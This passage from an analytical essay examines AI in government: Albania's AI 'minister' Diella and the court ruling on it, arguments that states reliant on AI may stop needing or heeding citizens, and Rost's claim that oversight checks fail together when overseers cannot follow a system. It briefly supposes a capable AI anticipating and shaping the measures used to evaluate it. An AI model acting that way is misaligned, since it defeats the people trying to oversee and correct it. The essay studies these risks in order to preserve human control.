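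The amendment that lets AI automate the freezing and unfreezing of tenders deserves more attention than the minister has received. A company's complaint can freeze a tender until officials respond. The people affected can therefore stop a decision, which is rare among the cases considered so far. Complaints would become more effective if the software froze tenders faster. But if it also judged whether the response to a complaint was good enough, a company that objected to one automated decision might need a second one to keep the tender frozen.

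Reasons would help such a company, but they could also help bidders manipulate procurement. U4 imagines bidders asking the system what to avoid if they want to win, or what losing bidders did right, and then tailoring their offers to its criteria. An honest firm would use the same answers to write a better bid. Albania could reduce the risk by giving the full reasons after it awards a contract, while there is still time to contest the award, and by letting auditors test the system on old bids.

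According to Brojka, Albania has prosecuted 30 former high officials in corruption cases, and an AI system trained on old tenders that corrupt officials decided could learn to favour the same companies. Its stated reasons might be price and experience, as the officials' presumably were.

### What parliament and the court did

Parliament could first question the arrangement on 18 September 2025. Rama gave the floor to Diella, and an avatar in traditional costume appeared on the chamber's screens. "I may not be human, but I am constitutional," it said, according to DW. Opposition members banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes. They boycotted the vote on the government's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament. Fortune (2025) reports that the opposition did not explain how it thought the government would use Diella to hide corruption, though so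 little had been published that it would have struggled to be specific.

Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party then asked the Constitutional Court to annul the parts of two presidential decrees that concerned Diella. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility that had no basis in the constitution or the law. The court announced its decision on 8 October 2026, thirteen months after the appointment. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) prints the announcement.

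The court considered three grounds on which it might hear the case and rejected them all:

- It can review general rules made by public bodies. It found that the decrees affected only the prime minister and created no new powers or structures, so they were not general rules.
- It can settle disputes over power between public bodies. It found that the deputies were not a party to such a dispute and that the decrees had not directly harmed them.
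- It can review whether a person is eligible for a constitutional office. It found that no such office-holder existed in this case, whatever the decrees called Diella.

The court published its full reasons on 9 November. The majority described Diella as a program without legal capacity, used as a tool for processing procurement data, and as neither a minister nor a ministry, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down. The majority's description is not good evidence that Diella was processing tenders, because the case was about the decrees' legal effect, not how the software worked.

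The deputies lost because Diella's title meant so little in law that there was nothing to annul. The court also stated a general principle that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, or alter who is accountable for them. This principle could matter more than the result, because if the procurement agency ever let software choose a winner with no official deciding, a losing bidder could argue that nobody with legal authority had made the decision. In Schauer's terms, the court has committed itself to the principle, and a bidder would have the direct interest that the deputies lacked. Whether the principle has any force will depend on a later case in which an official approved the software's choice without reading it.

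### A state that no longer needs its people

Albania's opposition could at least get a hearing. Kulveit and colleagues ask why governments respond to such challenges, and whether they still would if AI did most of the work.

Their argument starts from two ways people influence a state. Explicit controls include elections and public consultations. Implicit influence, which they suggest may be more important, comes from the state's dependence on its people. A state needs workers to run its economy and offices, taxpayers to fund it, soldiers to defend it, and citizens who mostly obey the law without being forced. This gave rulers reason to offer something in return, such as schools and political rights in states that needed skilled workers and motivated armies. Dictatorships depend on people too, because they need staff for their security services and have to worry about uprisings and coups.

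AI could weaken each form of dependence. If AI systems produce most of the wealth, the state can tax the profits and has less reason to care whether its people are educated or productive. If machines do most of the policing and fighting, the government has less to fear from soldiers who refuse orders, and better surveillance could let it stop protests before they grow. If AI drafts and interprets the laws, fewer officials can bend a cruel rule, and citizens may need an AI system just to find out what the rule is.

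This could happen without anyone planning it, because competition with other states, lower costs and the wish for more predictable officials would each push governments in the same direction. Having every AI system do exactly what its users asked would not be enough to prevent it, because the problem lies in what the state has reason to ask for. Having the government share out the wealth from AI, a commonly proposed remedy, could make matters worse, because people would then depend for their income on a state that needed them less.

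A calculation shows how this would affect the fifth step. Suppose the benefits office's stricter rule saves $30 million a year. The government collects $10 billion a year from people's work and expects to lose 0.5% of that, or $50 million, through strikes, emigration and unpaid taxes if it ignores complaints about the rule. That is more than the rule saves, so the government drops it. Now suppose that AI companies provide most of the revenue and people's work brings in only $2 billion. The same 0.5% loss is now $10 million, so the government saves money by keeping the rule. The letters, the inspector's report and the complaints could be identical in the two cases. Bovens's forum could still demand an explanation, but it would have lost much of its power to impose consequences.

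Kulveit and colleagues support this with a comparison to rentier states, which get their income from sources such as oil instead of from taxing their people. Citizens who pay no tax tend to take less part in politics, and the government can use the income to keep the elite and the army loyal. Such a state may choose to provide excellent services, but its people have few means of making it continue if it decides to stop.

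The comparison with oil states probably understates how far AI could free a government from relying on people. Oil can pay for clerks and soldiers, who might object to an order, but it cannot replace them, whereas AI could. The comparison probably also overstates how much new income weakens democracy. Norway has earned vast sums from oil and remained a democracy, most likely because its voters and courts had firm control of the state before anyone found the oil. New income seems to entrench whatever balance of power already exists. This fits the UAE, which grew rich on oil and has no personal income tax. Its residents had little formal power before the AI plan, so the plan cannot have caused that.

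The calculation also leaves out people the state already has little economic need for. Benefit claimants who cannot work pay little tax and cannot strike, yet American courts send back thousands of disability decisions a year, and Australia eventually repaid its Robodebt victims. Law, elections and other people's sense of fairness evidently have some influence even when the state does not depend on the people affected. But Robodebt went on for about four years, and the government might have acted sooner if the debts had fallen on people it needed more.

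### Checks that weaken together

A government might lose the ability to judge its AI systems even if it still wants to correct them. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government rest on an unstated assumption that the people who oversee an institution can roughly follow what it does. He calls this "cognitive comparability". The assumption has always held, so nobody has had to design institutions without it.

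His example of a working arrangement is a central bank, whose staff know far more about money than legislators do. It is kept accountable because it publishes minutes, its leaders testify before the legislature, and politicians can eventually replace them. These checks are fairly independent. If the minutes are obscure, a committee with good economists can still ask hard questions, and if the answers are evasive, everyone can see whether inflation is on target.

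Rost then imagines an AI system with a limited, constitutional role in government and abilities far beyond any human institution's. The legislature can read the system's explanations without being able to tell whether they are sound, summon its operators without knowing what to ask, and replace it without knowing when it should. All three checks fail because each depends on the legislature being able to evaluate the system independently.

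The danger is the same as when an agency and Congress rent the same model. If each check misses 20% of serious faults, three independent checks would all miss 8 of every 1,000 faults, while three that fail together could all miss 200.

Rost distinguishes opacity, which disclosure or better tools can fix, from incomprehensibility, where people could see all of a system's reasoning and still not follow it. Nothing known about Albania or the UAE is incomprehensible in this sense. Outsiders cannot evaluate Albania's procurement software because the government has published almost nothing about it. These cases are therefore weak evidence for Rost's argument, but they are also more hopeful, since publication would fix much of the problem.

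Rost's argument seems weakest for offices that make thousands of similar decisions. An inspector can rerun 1,000 claims with the addresses changed and learn that villages are at a disadvantage, however the system reasons. Rost accepts that people might trust an authority on its record without understanding it. But he replies that a much more capable system could anticipate the measures and shape them, and might be the only one able to tell whether they still captured what people cared about. This is more worrying for a national economic policy, which has one outcome and nothing to compare it with, than for a decision about a warehouse worker's allowance.

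In a companion paper, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Rost looks for early signs of the problem in six existing arrangements, from software that advises judges on sentencing to the voluntary commitments of leading AI companies. The people affected often lacked acceptable justifications for decisions and effective ways to contest them, even where the software was simple. The power to correct or halt a system was better preserved, especially where institutions were well designed. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, can recall an AI medical device or withdraw its authorisation, and its reviewers can still assess most of the more than 1,250 it has approved. Rost made all the ratings himself, and he warns that the arrangements for the most capable systems were also the least developed, so he cannot tell whether capability or poor design caused the problems.

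### What people could still do about it

*Why do we need social singularity?* objects more broadly that gradual scenarios contain many feedback loops that make things worse and none that counteract them. It argues that these scenarios describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight. The paper borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology as an open door, which people still have to decide to walk through. It also predicts that the anticipation of powerful AI will provoke conflict before the technology arrives.

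Albania supports this last point. The opposition disrupted parliament and went to court over an AI minister that had not, as far as anyone could show, decided any tenders. But the deputies lost, and a theory that predicts opposition doesn't necessarily predict that it will succeed. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect AI surveillance and policing to make it less effective, and anyone making the critique would have to rebut that. It also matters who makes the choice. In the UAE, it belongs to ministers whose superiors judge them on their speed.

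Courts and voters remain the best reason to doubt that governments will soon be able to ignore people. The Australian government stopped averaging incomes when it faced a case it could not defend, and an Arkansas judge stopped the use of the home care formula across the state. Elections also change the calculation about the $30 million rule. If the governing party might lose its majority by ignoring the claimants, it will probably give way even when their work brings in almost nothing. A party with a safe majority, or a government that no election can remove, would not face this risk.

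A formal power can also be too weak to complete the fifth step. In the European Union, national parliaments can object that a proposed law should be left to member states. If enough of them object within eight weeks, the European Commission must review its proposal but may keep it. In 2012 twelve parliaments objected to a proposed law on the right to strike and similar collective action. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said this was because governments would not support it, not because it accepted the objections. Rost concludes that the procedure worked only because the politics already favoured withdrawal. A right to make an AI-run office reconsider would have the same weakness, whereas an elected body that could suspend the office's system would be in a much stronger position.

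Legibility may therefore be more useful while a government still needs its workers and taxpayers than afterwards. During that time, they can demand laws that will bind it later, such as a right of appeal, a power for parliament to suspend a system, or a duty to keep an alternative ready. To bargain for such laws, people need to know what they are giving up. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the loss of human influence as it happens, for example by tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI systems make. A public office could report how many claims were read by a person and how many of its staff could still decide a claim themselves.

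The argument is plausible, and Norway's history is consistent with it, but nobody has yet tested it on AI. It also assumes that people already have some bargaining power. In the UAE, better information would mostly help the rulers, who also struggle to supervise dozens of ministries full of agents. They may well require those agents to give good reasons, but the reasons would be written for the cabinet, not for the resident whose permit an agent refused.

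### Taking a function back

Even a parliament with full authority and a clear reason to switch a system off may keep it running because too few officials are left to do the work by hand. Suppose the benefits office decides 100,000 claims a year and an experienced official would need two hours for each. That is 200,000 hours of work, enough for about 120 full-time officials. If only ten are left, they can decide roughly 8,000 claims a year, and the other 92,000 people must wait. Arkansas had a smaller version of this problem when a judge barred its formula, although its nurses were still visiting people and asking the questions. A minister might keep a system she knew to be unfair because stopping it would hurt more people.

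Skills may disappear before AI takes over the jobs that need them, through what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. Once people expect AI to take over a kind of work, employers stop training for it and students stop choosing it, which makes the takeover harder to avoid. A procurement expert in Albania raised an early version of this worry with Brojka, saying that staff needed training so that human knowledge would not be lost to unquestioned automation. The procurement agency's staff get regular training on technology, but it is unclear whether this covers the use of AI in public administration.

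The UAE plans to train 80,000 federal employees to use AI agents, with support from nine technology companies, according to *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026). The training should help them supervise the agents and perhaps notice faults, but an official who has learned to manage a tax-auditing agent has not necessarily learned to audit a company. In ten years, the people who did the work before 2026 will be retiring.

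The office could take a function back without returning it to people, by going back to an earlier version of the model or hiring another provider. This would be faster and cheaper than recruiting 110 officials, and FedAI's many partners might make it easier for an Emirati ministry to switch. The first option requires that the earlier version still exists, and both work only if the contract allows the change and the fault is confined to the model being replaced. If the fault lies in the past decisions that every model uses as a guide, a new provider's model would reproduce it.

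The office could also have officials decide a random 5% of claims from start to finish. That would be 5,000 claims and 10,000 hours a year, or the work of about six people. These officials could not replace the system in an emergency, but they could train others and show an inspector what "substantially limits" means to someone who has met the claimants. Parliament could also compare their decisions with the system's, provided the officials made theirs before seeing what the system had decided.
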